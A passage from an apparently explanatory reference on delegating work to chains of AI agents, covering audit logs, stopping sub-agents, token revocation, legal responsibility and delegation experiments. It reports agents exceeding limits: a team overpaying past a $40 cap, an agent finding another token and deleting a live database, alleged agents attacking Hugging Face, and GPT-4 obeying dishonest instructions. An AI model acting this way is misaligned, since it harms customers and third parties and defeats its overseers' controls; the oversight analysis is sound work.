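Even having the earlier total might not be enough to keep an agent within the cap. In 33 of the 48 runs in which the total went over $40, the agent that crossed the cap already had the earlier total in its context. Only six of those agents had searched the policy, and only one explicitly acknowledged the cap. The researchers had also given the agents reasons not to check. Looking up the payment history took six simulated minutes, while the agents had between six and ten minutes to meet their targets, and larger payments raised the customer's satisfaction score. The agents broke the cap in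 26 of 30 runs under greater pressure to perform, compared with 21 of 30 under mild pressure. The 78% figure is therefore not an estimate for real companies, though targets for speed and satisfaction are common in customer service.

### One check where the money leaves

The researchers fixed this by adding a simple check to the payment software. It compares each new payment with everything the customer has received that quarter, whichever agent paid it. In 20 new runs, no customer's total went over $40.

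The new runs all used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had broken the cap in only two of its six original runs, so the comparison with 78% is unfair. This matters less here than in the repaired delegation test, where a model still had to withhold information. Here the software blocks the payment, so the result shouldn't depend on the model. A company that copies the repair should have the software check and record each payment in one step. Otherwise two agents working in parallel could both see a total of $30, both pay $10, and bring it to $50.

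In some runs of the repaired workflow, the software blocked one agent's request for compensation and finance then rejected it, but another agent made the payment on its own authority. The total stayed below $40, so the new check did not stop the payment. A refusal therefore has to apply to the request, whichever agent makes it next. Otherwise, an orchestrator that is refused can try another sub-agent.

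### Totals that software can't add up

Money is the easy case because amounts add up. With information, several queries together can reveal something that no single query would. Suppose the sales director is allowed to see regional totals but not individual customers' terms. One query agent finds that discounts in the northern region came to €400,000. Another excludes the region's largest customer, to check whether it skews the total, and gets €340,000. Both totals are permitted, but the difference shows that the customer received €60,000 in discounts.

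*Authorization Architectures* reviewed 89 sources and found no mechanism that limits the combined use of information to what the original task allows. Muruaga's forbidden pairs of actions would stop the combinations that someone had listed, but nobody can list every pair of totals whose difference reveals confidential information. Asking the director to approve both queries wouldn't help, because the director isn't supposed to have that information. For the most sensitive figures, the company can refuse any total that leaves out a single customer, but some legitimate questions about margin will then go unanswered.

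## Tracing an action to a person and stopping a chain

Limits and approvals apply before an agent acts. Afterwards, the company may need to find out who authorised the action and stop any agents in the chain that are still running.

### What a complete record contains

Suppose an auditor at the sales director's company wants to know why an agent read the discount table at 9:14 on a Tuesday. A complete record would show who asked for the work, which agents passed it on, what limits applied, what the last agent did, and which data it used.

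The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group with contributors from Google, IBM and Amazon, recommends log fields for answering such questions. Each entry should identify the agent, the person it acts for, the resource, the action, the permissions used and the policy version. It should also show whether the system allowed the action, and why. Entries from the same piece of work share a number, called a correlation ID. An auditor can search for that number and sort the results by depth of delegation to see the whole chain. This works only if every agent's software passes the number on. If one brief lacks it, the log will contain two unconnected chains, and the second will seem to begin with a query agent.

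How many of the five questions a log can answer also depends on the identity that the agents use.

| Question | Agents share a service account | Agents impersonate the director |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Unknown | The director, or someone using the director's credentials |
| Which agents passed the task on? | Unknown | Unknown, and there is no sign of an agent |
| What limits applied? | Those of the account, whatever the task | Those of the director, whatever the task |
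| What did the last agent do? | Recorded | Recorded |
| Which data did it use? | Recorded | Recorded |

A company can partly make up for a shared account by having the orchestrator's software keep its own log and matching the times in that log to the account's activity. But if the finance team's agents use the same account in the same minute, the match is a guess. The coalition tells companies to eliminate shared accounts as a first step, but it also describes a "crew" arrangement in which collaborating agents share one. A company that uses this arrangement would need another field to tell the agents apart.

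The agents must not be able to edit the log. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) quotes Jai Dargan, the head of a software company, who recommends a record that allows only additions and is outside the agent's reach. Dargan has products to sell, but the advice is sound because a coding agent with shell access could otherwise delete the log of its own commands.

### One of the director's twelve queries

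Snowflake's records show how far a company can trace an action today. One example is the discount agent's third query, the first with the right region code. This example assumes that the company built its agents in Snowflake, that the analysis agent runs the discount agent instead of borrowing its tools, and that both act for the director.

In July, Snowflake added a column to its query history for the type of agent that directly ran each query (Snowflake, *New agent_type column in QUERY_HISTORY views*, 2026). The type can be a named Cortex Agent, a "lite" agent that exists only for one request, or an external agent from another vendor. In August, Snowflake added a list of all the agents involved to its data access history, ordered from the agent nearest to the data to the top-level agent (Snowflake, *ACCESS_HISTORY view*, 2026).

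In simplified form, the access record for the discount agent's query might be:

```
query_start_time:       2026-10-06 09:14:07
user_name:              SALES_DIRECTOR
base_objects_accessed:  SALES.FINANCE.DISCOUNTS
                        (REGION_CODE, DISCOUNT_RATE)
agents_info: [
  { "agentType": "CORTEX_AGENT",
    "agentId": "52",
    "agentName": "SALES.AGENTS.DISCOUNT_AGENT" },
  { "agentType": "CORTEX_AGENT",
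    "agentId": "47",
    "agentName": "SALES.AGENTS.ANALYSIS_AGENT" }
]
```

The auditor reads the list from the bottom up and sees that the director used the analysis agent, which used the discount agent, which read two columns of the discount table. Each row of the list also has a query ID, which the auditor can use to find the SQL in the query history. Another column lists any row filters and masks that Snowflake applied. This gives the auditor part of the answer about limits, and could show that the director's figures left out rows the director is not allowed to see.

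The director's name appears because the agents worked in the director's session. Snowflake's *Agent identity* distinguishes such "delegated" agents from "autonomous" ones, which have their own identity. If an autonomous agent ran the same analysis every Monday, the user name would be the agent's, and no column in this example would contain a person's name. The company would need a separate record of who set up the schedule and who is now in charge of the agent.

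### Steps and reasons missing from the record

The row shows that the analysis agent was above the discount agent in the chain, but it contains neither the brief nor the director's question, so an auditor can't tell from it why the analysis agent chose discounts as a possible cause. If the director asked two questions in the same minute, these columns alone would not show which query belonged to which question. Snowflake stores agent conversation events elsewhere, and its *GET_AI_OBSERVABILITY_EVENTS* describes a function for retrieving them. To explain a hand-over, the auditor has to combine those events with the row.

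The access history also omits failed queries, which appear only in the query history, according to Snowflake's reference page *ACCESS_HISTORY view*. The list of data the chain used would therefore leave out the cost agent's failed query for the third warehouse. It would also leave out an agent's failed attempts to open the payroll, which may be the best early sign that the agent has strayed from its task.

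The record has the least detail on the agents that are least familiar to the company. A lite agent has an ID but no name, and an external agent has neither. If the company bought its orchestrator from one vendor and its query agents from another, the list might consist of two identical entries for external agents. Snowflake treats an agent that connects with only a personal access token as a person and leaves it off the list.

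The company's records also cover only its own account. If the company shares its sales table with a distributor, the distributor's queries on that table appear only in the distributor's records. If the chart agent sends figures to an outside charting service, Snowflake can record that an agent read the figures, but not what the service did with them. Reid and colleagues argue more broadly that when a chain crosses between companies, no single organisation's controls reach all the failures that can result. A workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* discussed "responsibility anchors", which include identity markers and custody records that travel with an agent between systems. The nested actor field in a token could carry some of this information, but the distributor would still have to log it and agree to hand over the log.

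The access history goes back one year, and an entry can take up to three hours to appear in it. That delay matters little to an auditor, but it means the history is no help in stopping a chain that started two minutes ago.

### What companies say about tracing agents

The most cited figure is that 68% of organisations can't tell agents' actions from humans'. It comes from *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), a report on an online survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The survey received 228 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells software for controlling agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

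Respondents rated how clearly they could distinguish AI agents' actions from humans', and 32% chose "very clearly". The other 68% include any who could tell them apart fairly well. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), left out the word "very". By November, Stojan, citing a later note from the alliance, wrote that 68% "cannot reliably tell" the two apart in their logs, which is a stronger claim than the survey supports.

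In the same survey, 25% of respondents strongly agreed and 44% somewhat agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to "the underlying context or initiator". This result is more encouraging but gets less attention.

A second survey by the alliance seems to contradict this. In *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), only 28% of respondents said they could reliably trace agents' actions to "a human or system" in all their environments. Another 46% could do so in some environments, 9% could not at all, and 16% were unsure. The survey had 285 responses from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Strata, which also sells identity software for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions.

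The two surveys' results are closer than the headline figures of 69% and 28% suggest. In the second, 74% said they could trace actions in at least some environments, close to the 69% who agreed in the first. In each survey, about a quarter gave the most confident answer. Overall, it seems that most of these security staff think they can trace some actions but few think they can trace all of them.

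Neither question shows that anyone can trace an action to a person. A "system" or a "context" counts as a successful answer, so a company that traced every refund to its ticketing software could have answered yes. Neither question covers chains of several agents separately, though these are probably harder to trace.

Both surveys are weak evidence. Their sponsors profit if companies worry about this problem, and respondents judged their own employers without having to provide evidence. The respondents may also not be typical. Cloud Security Alliance's *Managing Access and Risk in AI-Enabled Environments*, an invitation to a survey on the same subject, asked for volunteers and offered a prize draw for gift cards and headphones. A much better study would pick ten agent actions from each company's last month and check whether the company could name the person who authorised each one.

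Respondents' optimism or worry is less likely to affect their answers about how their company has set up its agents. In Baron's survey, which allowed more than one answer, 43% said that their agents use shared service accounts and 31% that agents act under a human user's identity. If these figures are even roughly right, many companies have logs that can't be used to answer the first two of the auditor's questions.

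### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

A person who cancels a request may stop only the first agent. Cai and colleagues explain that a parent agent usually doesn't wait for a new sub-agent to finish, and that the sub-agent runs in its own session. Unless the software keeps a list of sub-agents and ends them along with the parent, the discount agent can keep querying the database and return its result to an agent that no longer exists. The director sees a cancelled request and has no reason to suspect that anything is still running.

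Stopping agents from the bottom up can fail as well. If an administrator stops only the discount agent, the analysis agent may treat this as an ordinary failure and create a replacement. A stop command should first block the creation of new agents, then stop the top agent, and then work down through its descendants.

Stopping a chain should also produce a list of what the chain has already done. Suppose someone stops a refund chain after one sub-agent has paid the customer but before another has updated the ticket. The ticket still looks unresolved, so without the list an employee might pay the refund again.

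Companies in Baron's survey use several ways to cut off an agent that misbehaves:

| Method | Share of respondents | Likely effect on a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the agent's identity | 49% | Blocks every agent that uses the identity, though their loops may continue |
| Revoke active session tokens | 49% | Blocks agents that depend on those tokens |
| Shut down the computing environment | 42% | Ends every agent inside it, but none elsewhere |
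| Manual review and intervention only | 21% | Depends on someone finding each agent |
| No clear mechanism | 7% | None |

The last column is an inference from how the methods work, because the survey did not cover chains. Under the first method, disabling a shared service account also stops the finance team's agents. If the agents impersonate the director, disabling the identity locks the director out. Staff may well hesitate to do either at nine in the morning when the only evidence is one odd query.

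Only 29% of respondents were very confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access. IDC (2026), a market research company, reports that 35% of security leaders cannot shut down a rogue agent at all, while 7% of respondents in Baron's survey said they had no clear mechanism. The difference probably comes more from how the questions were worded than from the companies themselves. A company would learn more from a timed drill than from either figure.

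Some agents keep running because nobody remembers to shut them down. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports on another vendor-sponsored survey, which uses the term "retirement debt" for agents that outlast their purpose and keep their permissions. South recommends deleting such an agent's identity from every connected system, because withdrawing only its current credentials leaves a registration that someone could reuse. The company also has to transfer or close anything the agent owns, such as stored files.

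### Which agent may end which

An orchestrator needs to be able to stop a sub-agent that has gone wrong, but a sub-agent shouldn't be able to stop the agent that checks its work. Cai and colleagues propose that, by default, agent *a* may end agent *b* only if *a* has the capability to end agents and is either *b*'s direct parent or the main agent at the top of the tree.

In the bug fix, the main agent could end any of the five sub-agents, the reviewer could end its three verifiers, and the verifiers couldn't end any agents. Real products don't always enforce these limits. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, Cai and colleagues found that an ordinary instruction could make one sub-agent end another with the same parent.

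The rule has a gap in deeper trees. Suppose a verifier creates a tester and then crashes. The reviewer has no right to end the tester because it is the tester's grandparent, and only the main agent can. Cai and colleagues describe a parent as having power over all its descendants, but their formula covers only its direct children. The description is better here because the tester exists because of the reviewer's task, so the reviewer should be able to end it.

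Their rule also doesn't cover people, because the tree starts with the main agent. The director should be able to stop the whole chain, and so should an administrator or the security team, especially when a trigger started it and no user is present. The software should stop the chain directly, because asking the main agent to end its sub-agents would make the stop depend on the model that may have caused the trouble.

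### Old instructions in a running sub-agent

A sub-agent can also do harm by carrying on with a task that has changed. Cai and colleagues describe the context it inherits as a snapshot. If parent *a* creates child *b* at time *t*₀, then

*m*(*b*) = *m*(*a*) at *t*₀

where *m* is what an agent has in memory. Later changes to the parent's memory don't reach the child.

Suppose the analysis agent briefs the discount agent at 9:14, and at 9:16 the director adds that the clearance sale shouldn't count. Only the analysis agent receives the message, so the discount agent includes the sale in its average. The same delay could cost money in the refund chain. A manager might tell the orchestrator to stop refunding a product while a sub-agent is already working through a list of those refunds. The sub-agent's token would still be valid because the manager changed an instruction and left the sub-agent's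 permissions in place.

Cai and colleagues propose a shared log in which the parent records every update or withdrawal. Before a child relies on something it inherited, it checks whether the parent has withdrawn that item since *t*₀. An auditor could also use the log to see which instructions applied at the time of an action. As defined, however, the check covers only withdrawals. A parent that changes an instruction must therefore also withdraw the old one, and its model has to detect that the director's new message contradicts an earlier brief.

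A simpler method for short tasks is to end the sub-agent and start another with the corrected brief. In the director's chain, this would repeat only a few queries. A log of changes makes more sense for a sub-agent that is three hours into a task.

### Withdrawing tokens that agents restricted themselves

South describes revocation in long chains as a largely unsolved problem, and the hardest case involves tokens that agents can restrict offline, such as Macaroons and Biscuits. An authorisation server can track the tokens it issues, but the analysis agent makes the restricted copies of a Macaroon itself, so the server may have no record of the discount agent's copy. If the director loses the authority that the token represents, the signature on that copy is still correct, because its calculation doesn't depend on the director's current authority.

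Every copy of a Macaroon keeps the original's identifier, so the database could block every copy by refusing that identifier. But it would first have to receive notice of the withdrawal and then check a list of withdrawn identifiers at each request, which gives up some of the independence that made offline tokens attractive. Refusing the identifier would also stop all three query agents when perhaps only one had gone wrong.

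The easiest remedy is to give tokens a short lifetime. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that tokens for delegated work last seconds to minutes. But an agent that makes 30 calls per second can still make 1,800 more if its token has a minute left. Short lifetimes are therefore better at ending access that someone forgot to revoke than at stopping a fast agent. They also help only once someone has told the server to stop issuing new tokens. In another vendor-sponsored survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that detecting and responding to incidents with agents took hours or days.

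South suggests limiting the number of uses instead, which caps the number of calls however fast the agent works. The limit has to apply to all copies together. If 300 sub-agents each hold a copy good for ten calls and the database counts each copy separately, the chain can make 3,000 calls. A limit on uses also doesn't distinguish harmless calls from destructive ones, and the agent at PocketOS deleted the live database with a single call.

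Systems can also notify each other of security events, such as the withdrawal of someone's access. OpenID's Shared Signals Framework is a standard way to do this almost immediately. Another OpenID protocol lets a company's login system send an application a command to end a user's session. Both could work across company boundaries, where no single administrator can reach every system, but only if each recipient acts on the messages. An outside charting service that doesn't act on them will accept an old token until it expires, so a company still needs short token lifetimes as a fallback.

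The coalition adds that withdrawing authority at any point in a chain should cancel everything delegated below it. If the analysis agent loses its authority, all three query agents should lose theirs. This requires a central service to keep an up-to-date record of who delegated to whom, which offline copying does not create by itself. The coalition also recommends a maximum depth for chains and allows a grace period for operations in progress. A grace period is sensible for a half-completed refund, but not for an agent that is deleting files.

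Even with these measures, a company still needs to end the agents themselves. An agent whose token has stopped working may find another, as the one at PocketOS did, and a token can still work after the agent that received it has ended if another agent has a copy. For the director's chain, which only reads, ending the agents and using tokens that last a minute or two is probably enough. The refund chain also needs a fresh check of its authority before each payment.

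### When the audit log becomes surveillance

Tracing agents more completely also lets a company learn more about the people who use them. A full record of the director's chain shows what the director asked, when, and what data the answers were based on. An employee who asks an HR agent about parental leave or redundancy pay creates the same kind of record. Customers have even less choice about being recorded, and the log of a refund chain may contain everything they wrote to the support agent. South warns that when agents are identifiable across several services, someone could combine the records into detailed profiles of their users.

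One reply is selective disclosure, which uses cryptographic methods such as zero-knowledge proofs to let an agent prove a single fact without revealing the identity behind it. An agent could prove that it has authority to read medical data, for example, without disclosing whose agent it is. South sees promise in this but considers it hard to combine with existing identity standards and regulations. Selective disclosure is most useful when agents deal with outsiders. A charting service must verify that a request is legitimate, but it doesn't need the director's name. Employees gain much less privacy, because their employer issued the identities and must be able to link an action to a person after a fraud.

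Another reply is to restrict who can read the logs. The Coalition for Secure AI requires providers that serve several organisations to keep each one's logs separate. This protects one company from another, but it doesn't protect employees from a manager who can read the log. Snowflake's arrangement is more useful for that because, according to the software vendor Bigeye, even Snowflake administrators need a special privilege to see the full content of conversations. Security staff can then see which agent read which table without reading what everyone typed. But the reason for a hand-over may appear only in the conversation, so a serious investigation will need the conversations too.

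The kind of search a company allows matters as much as the kind of record it keeps. The coalition's example searches include one that reconstructs a single chain and another that chronologically lists every action taken on behalf of a given user. The second is valuable after someone has stolen an employee's password, but it would also let a manager review everything agents did for an employee over a week. A company could let its security team run searches that start from a suspicious action, and require a second person's approval for any search that starts from an employee's name.

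## Who is responsible for what a sub-agent does

A colleague had approved in advance the kind of correction the Invoice Reconciler made. Suppose the correction was wrong, and the company paid a supplier €9,000 too little. Even a complete log would not settle who owes the supplier the money, or whether anyone did something wrong.

### Cause, liability and blame

| Question | What the answer depends on | Likely answer for the wrong correction |
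|---|---|---|
| Who caused it? | Whose actions led to it | The accountant, the colleague and both agents |
| Who is liable for it? | Whom the law obliges to pay or put it right | The company, which still owes the supplier €9,000 |
| Who is to blame for it? | Who should have acted differently, and could have | Perhaps the colleague, perhaps nobody |

The accountant helped cause the error by asking a reasonable question, and nobody would criticise the accountant for that. Liability without blame is also common. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), part of an influential summary of US law, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

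The claim that chains of agents weaken responsibility is mainly about blame. Courts can make a company pay even if they find no individual to blame.

### The argument that nobody is to blame

Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that seems to call for blame when nobody deserves it. Applied to chains of agents, the argument runs:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they knew it might happen and could have prevented it.
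2. Each agent added to a chain reduces the authoriser's knowledge and control.
3. No agent in the chain can itself be to blame.
4. So some harms that chains cause have nobody to blame.

The first premise wrongly excuses carelessness. If the colleague approved all corrections without asking how large they could be, failing to foresee a €9,000 error is no excuse. We blame people for what they should have found out as well as for what they knew. The premise is plausible if it covers both, but the argument is then much weaker, because a chain that is hard to follow gives a company more reason to investigate before using it.

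There may still be errors that no reasonable investigation would have revealed. Negligence law depends on whether someone took reasonable care, so Hawthorne suggests in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that it may be a poor fit for agents if such care can't remove the risk to outsiders. Even so, Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards.

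The second premise is true of the sales director, who never saw the twelve queries. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail. But this is only a tendency, because an agent that checks another's work may increase the authoriser's control, and software keeps records that human assistants usually don't.

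A deeper objection is that the company controls whether to use a chain of sub-agents in the first place. A drunk driver may be unable to steer, but we blame the driver for getting into the car. Similarly, a company that can't follow what its agents do could have chosen not to start them, or to start fewer with less access.

California argues that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents did in a lawsuit filed on 16 November 2026 and still undecided. The state alleges that during testing, 700 of the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took 17,600 actions over two and a half days, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). That is far too many for anyone to have approved individually. In response to talk of "rogue" systems, the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI decided to test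 models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). If the allegations are true, the fact that no employee chose the individual actions hardly reduces OpenAI's responsibility.

This objection is strong against a reckless company but weaker against a careful one. A company might test its refund chain for months, cap the payments, and still have an agent confuse two customers in a way nobody had seen before. Choosing to use the chain was then reasonable, so that choice can't be what makes someone blameworthy. The objection also moves the blame from the accountant, who only used software the company provided, to the manager or administrator who decided to deploy it. It therefore supports the claim that somebody is responsible, but that may not be the person who made the request.

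### Blaming the agent, or the company

A one-time sub-agent is hard to blame for an error. It has usually ended before anyone discovers the error, when it is too late to correct it, and it has no money to compensate the supplier and no reputation to lose. Someone who thinks the purpose of blame is to change behaviour might still blame agents in general, because an agent can state the rule it broke and behave differently after a correction. Reid and colleagues write about agents that "plan" and "negotiate", but add that these words don't imply moral agency.

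Blaming the company as a whole is more promising. Companies set policies, can learn from mistakes, and can apologise and pay. People already blame a bank for a badly run payment system without blaming a particular banker. On this view, the agents are part of how the company acts, and the company can be to blame for the wrong correction even if no individual employee is. Critics may find this unsatisfying, since a fine falls largely on shareholders who had no part in the decision.

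The conclusion also goes further than the premises, which cover only the authoriser and the agents. In the compensation test by Ma and colleagues, five agents together paid a customer more than the $40 cap, although none exceeded its own limit. If this happened in a real company, it would be odd to say that nobody was to blame, because whoever put the cap in a handbook without making the payment software enforce it could have prevented the overpayment. At PocketOS, there is a case for blaming both the people who left a powerful token in a file and the hosting company, whose system executed the deletion immediately.

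In most of this reference's examples, someone could have prevented the harm with ordinary care, but often that was not the person who made the request. Chains of sub-agents make it harder to find who could have prevented the harm, and can divide the blame among several people who each made a small mistake. If everyone took reasonable care, the harm is an accident. Accidents also happened before AI, and the remaining problem is who should pay for them.

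### The law on human sub-agents

The law has long dealt with people who pass on work that was delegated to them. In the Restatement, an "agent" acts on behalf of another person, the "principal", and under that person's control. Section 3.15 defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do work the agent had agreed to do for the principal. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. An agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so.

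Suppose the company had hired a bookkeeping firm to check its invoices, and the firm, with the company's permission, appointed a freelancer who made the wrong correction. Under section 3.15, the firm is responsible to the company for the freelancer's mistake. Under Section 2351 of the California Civil Code, a lawfully appointed sub-agent represents the principal just as the original agent does, and the original agent is not responsible to third persons for the sub-agent's acts. So the supplier claims the money from the company, and the company can claim it from the firm.

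In the software case, the assistant takes the place of the firm, and the Invoice Reconciler takes the place of the freelancer. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, so neither program is legally an agent. The company still owes the supplier, but although the assistant created the sub-agent, the company can't recover the €9,000 from the assistant as it could have from the firm.

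The rules on authority also need adapting. A human agent has actual authority for an act if the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants it done. For software, a court would presumably have to look instead at what people's instructions and settings allowed. A setting such as the one that turns on delegation in Operator could then count as the principal's permission to appoint a subagent, although the person who switched it on may not have known which sub-agents the software would create.

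Apparent authority is easier to apply, because it depends on what an outsider reasonably believes from the principal's conduct. If an agent promises a refund in a company's official support chat, the customer has good reason to think the promise comes from the company, however many agents helped produce the message.

The vendor of the orchestrator might be able to take the place of the bookkeeping firm, since a vendor is a legal person and can pay. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed on an agency theory against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, but did not find Workday liable. PYMNTS describes the screening tool as the employers' agent, while Insure Your Agent, a website about liability for AI agents, describes the vendor as the agent, which fits the Restatement better. The theory may not cover every vendor, because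 agency requires the agent to consent to act for the principal, and a vendor that merely licenses an orchestrator may never have agreed to check anyone's invoices.

Security researchers sometimes borrow the law's terms for delegation without the duties that go with them. Ibrahim and Li model their permission system on delegation in contract law, where a delegator passes a duty to a delegate, who must perform it for a third party. Their software can give a sub-agent permission to read a table, but it can't place the sub-agent under a duty to anyone.

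### The tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight after a grandmother died. The chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after booking, but employees later told Moffatt that the airline did not allow this. Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the two fares. Hedley (2024) quotes the decision's account of these facts in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*.

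The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ruled for Moffatt in February 2024. It found that the airline owed a duty of care to people who used the chatbot and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Thompson (2024) reports damages of $650.88 in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

The case is famous for an argument that Air Canada lost. The tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission," as quoted by the law firm Lerners. The wording about a separate entity is the tribunal's, although later accounts often attribute it to the airline.

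If the same reasoning applied to a chain of agents, a company could not avoid liability by showing that the support agent had repeated a mistake by the Billing Specialist. But *Moffatt* is weak support for any general rule. Hedley calls it a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. It also concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information, not an agent that took an action. The decision rested on the airline's lack of care, so a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence.

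### Later cases

Two German courts reached similar results in 2026. In the first case, a consumer organisation sued over misleading advertising after a chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a company run by two doctors, allegedly told consumers that the doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors responsible whatever data had gone into the chatbot, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. The court allowed an appeal against its ruling.

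In the second case, a court held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries above its search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, adds that a disclaimer did not protect Google either, partly because only Google could correct the system. Google said it would appeal.

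DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable (liable without fault) for what their chatbots tell consumers. The German decisions support this view, but *Moffatt* does not, because the tribunal based liability on the company's failure to take care.

The most important decision about an agent that acts, rather than one that answers, is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes a browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of the Amazon store, and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. On 4 August 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted an order against Perplexity. The court called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" (quoted by the law firm Ballard Spahr, 2026) and reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed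 Amazon's computers.

Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains why the result depended on how Perplexity built the product. The assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received instructions for navigating the site, but only the user's own browser contacted Amazon. The judges stressed that they were not creating a new set of legal rules for agents. In many companies' agent chains, by contrast, the agents run on a vendor's servers and may contact other systems from there.

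If every agent is treated as a tool, the length of a chain doesn't matter, because using five tools is legally much like using one. But the statute punishes only people who access a computer intentionally. Suppose a sub-agent checking invoices found a supplier's password and logged in to the supplier's system. The accountant didn't intend this, and a tool has no intentions in law. According to Stockopedia, one of the judges at the hearing asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" If the answer is no, perhaps nobody broke this law, although the supplier could still sue the company on other grounds.

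| Case | Who or what the court or tribunal held responsible | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 | The airline, for its chatbot's advice | Decided by a small-claims tribunal |
| Aesthetify, 2026 | The doctors who ran the company | Appeal allowed |
| Google's AI summaries, 2026 | Google, for the summaries' content | Temporary order; Google to appeal |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity*, 2026 | The user, as the one who accessed the site | Back with the lower court |
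| California v. OpenAI, 2026 | No decision yet | Filed in November |

None of these decisions depended on one agent handing a task to another. They make it unlikely that a court would accept a sub-agent as the responsible party, but they don't settle how a court would divide responsibility among the people and companies behind a chain of agents.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts duties on "deployers", organisations that use AI systems in their work. For high-risk systems, Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. High-risk uses include selecting job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. The sales director's question about margin and an ordinary refund are almost certainly not high-risk uses.

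In a chain that screens job applicants, the overseer needs authority over the system and also needs to know when a sub-agent has rejected an applicant and why. Seeing only the orchestrator's final ranking would not be enough. Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake* notes that a deployer can become liable as a provider, the Act's term for the supplier of a system, by rebranding, substantially modifying or repurposing the system. A company that connected a general-purpose orchestrator to its job applications could therefore take on more duties than it expected.

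The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. A company should check the current text before relying on the original date.

### Experiments on people who delegate

Experiments suggest that delegating can itself make people less honest, whereas the argument about responsibility assumes that people would act the same way with or without a chain of delegation. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants in total.

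In the first experiment, 597 people each had ten die rolls to report and were paid one cent per point reported, so they could earn more by lying. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reporting to a machine, and the researchers varied how they could instruct it. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty was very similar.

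| How participants handled the reporting | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated most when they could state a goal and leave the method to the machine. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to the moral discomfort of explicitly ordering a lie, which people can avoid by setting a vague goal.

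In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more of it from machines than from humans. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, human agents followed fully dishonest instructions 42% of the time, although refusing cost them money, while GPT-4 followed them 93% of the time. In a similar test about declaring income for tax, the figures were 26% for humans and 61% for GPT-4. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also mostly complied. A prohibition at the end of the user's instructions worked best to prevent cheating, but it had to name the specific form.

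Earlier research studied human intermediaries. In *Shifting the blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher let people choose between a fair and an unfair division of money or delegate the choice to someone else. Those who delegated largely escaped punishment from other participants when the result was unfair. Paharia and colleagues found in *Dirty work, clean hands* (2009) that people may judge a harm less severely when someone causes it through an intermediary. When people thought more carefully, their judgement depended on whether the intermediary had really reduced that person's knowledge or control. This finding is close to the first two premises of the argument about blame.

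None of this work tested a chain of several AI agents, and Köbis and colleagues leave teams of agents to future research. The experiments still give reason for concern, because a person who uses an orchestrator typically states a goal, much like the participants with the dial. For example, a manager who tells an orchestrator to "get refund costs down" never has to ask anyone to mislead a customer.

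The second concern is the loss of people who might refuse. If a fully dishonest instruction had to pass through two people who each complied 42% of the time, independently, it would get past both in about 18% of cases (0.42²). With two AI agents that each complied 93% of the time, the figure would be about 86%. This is only an illustration, because it assumes that the instruction arrives unchanged and uses rates from old models. Current models may refuse far more often. Even so, a company that replaces several employees with AI agents can't assume that one of the agents will object.

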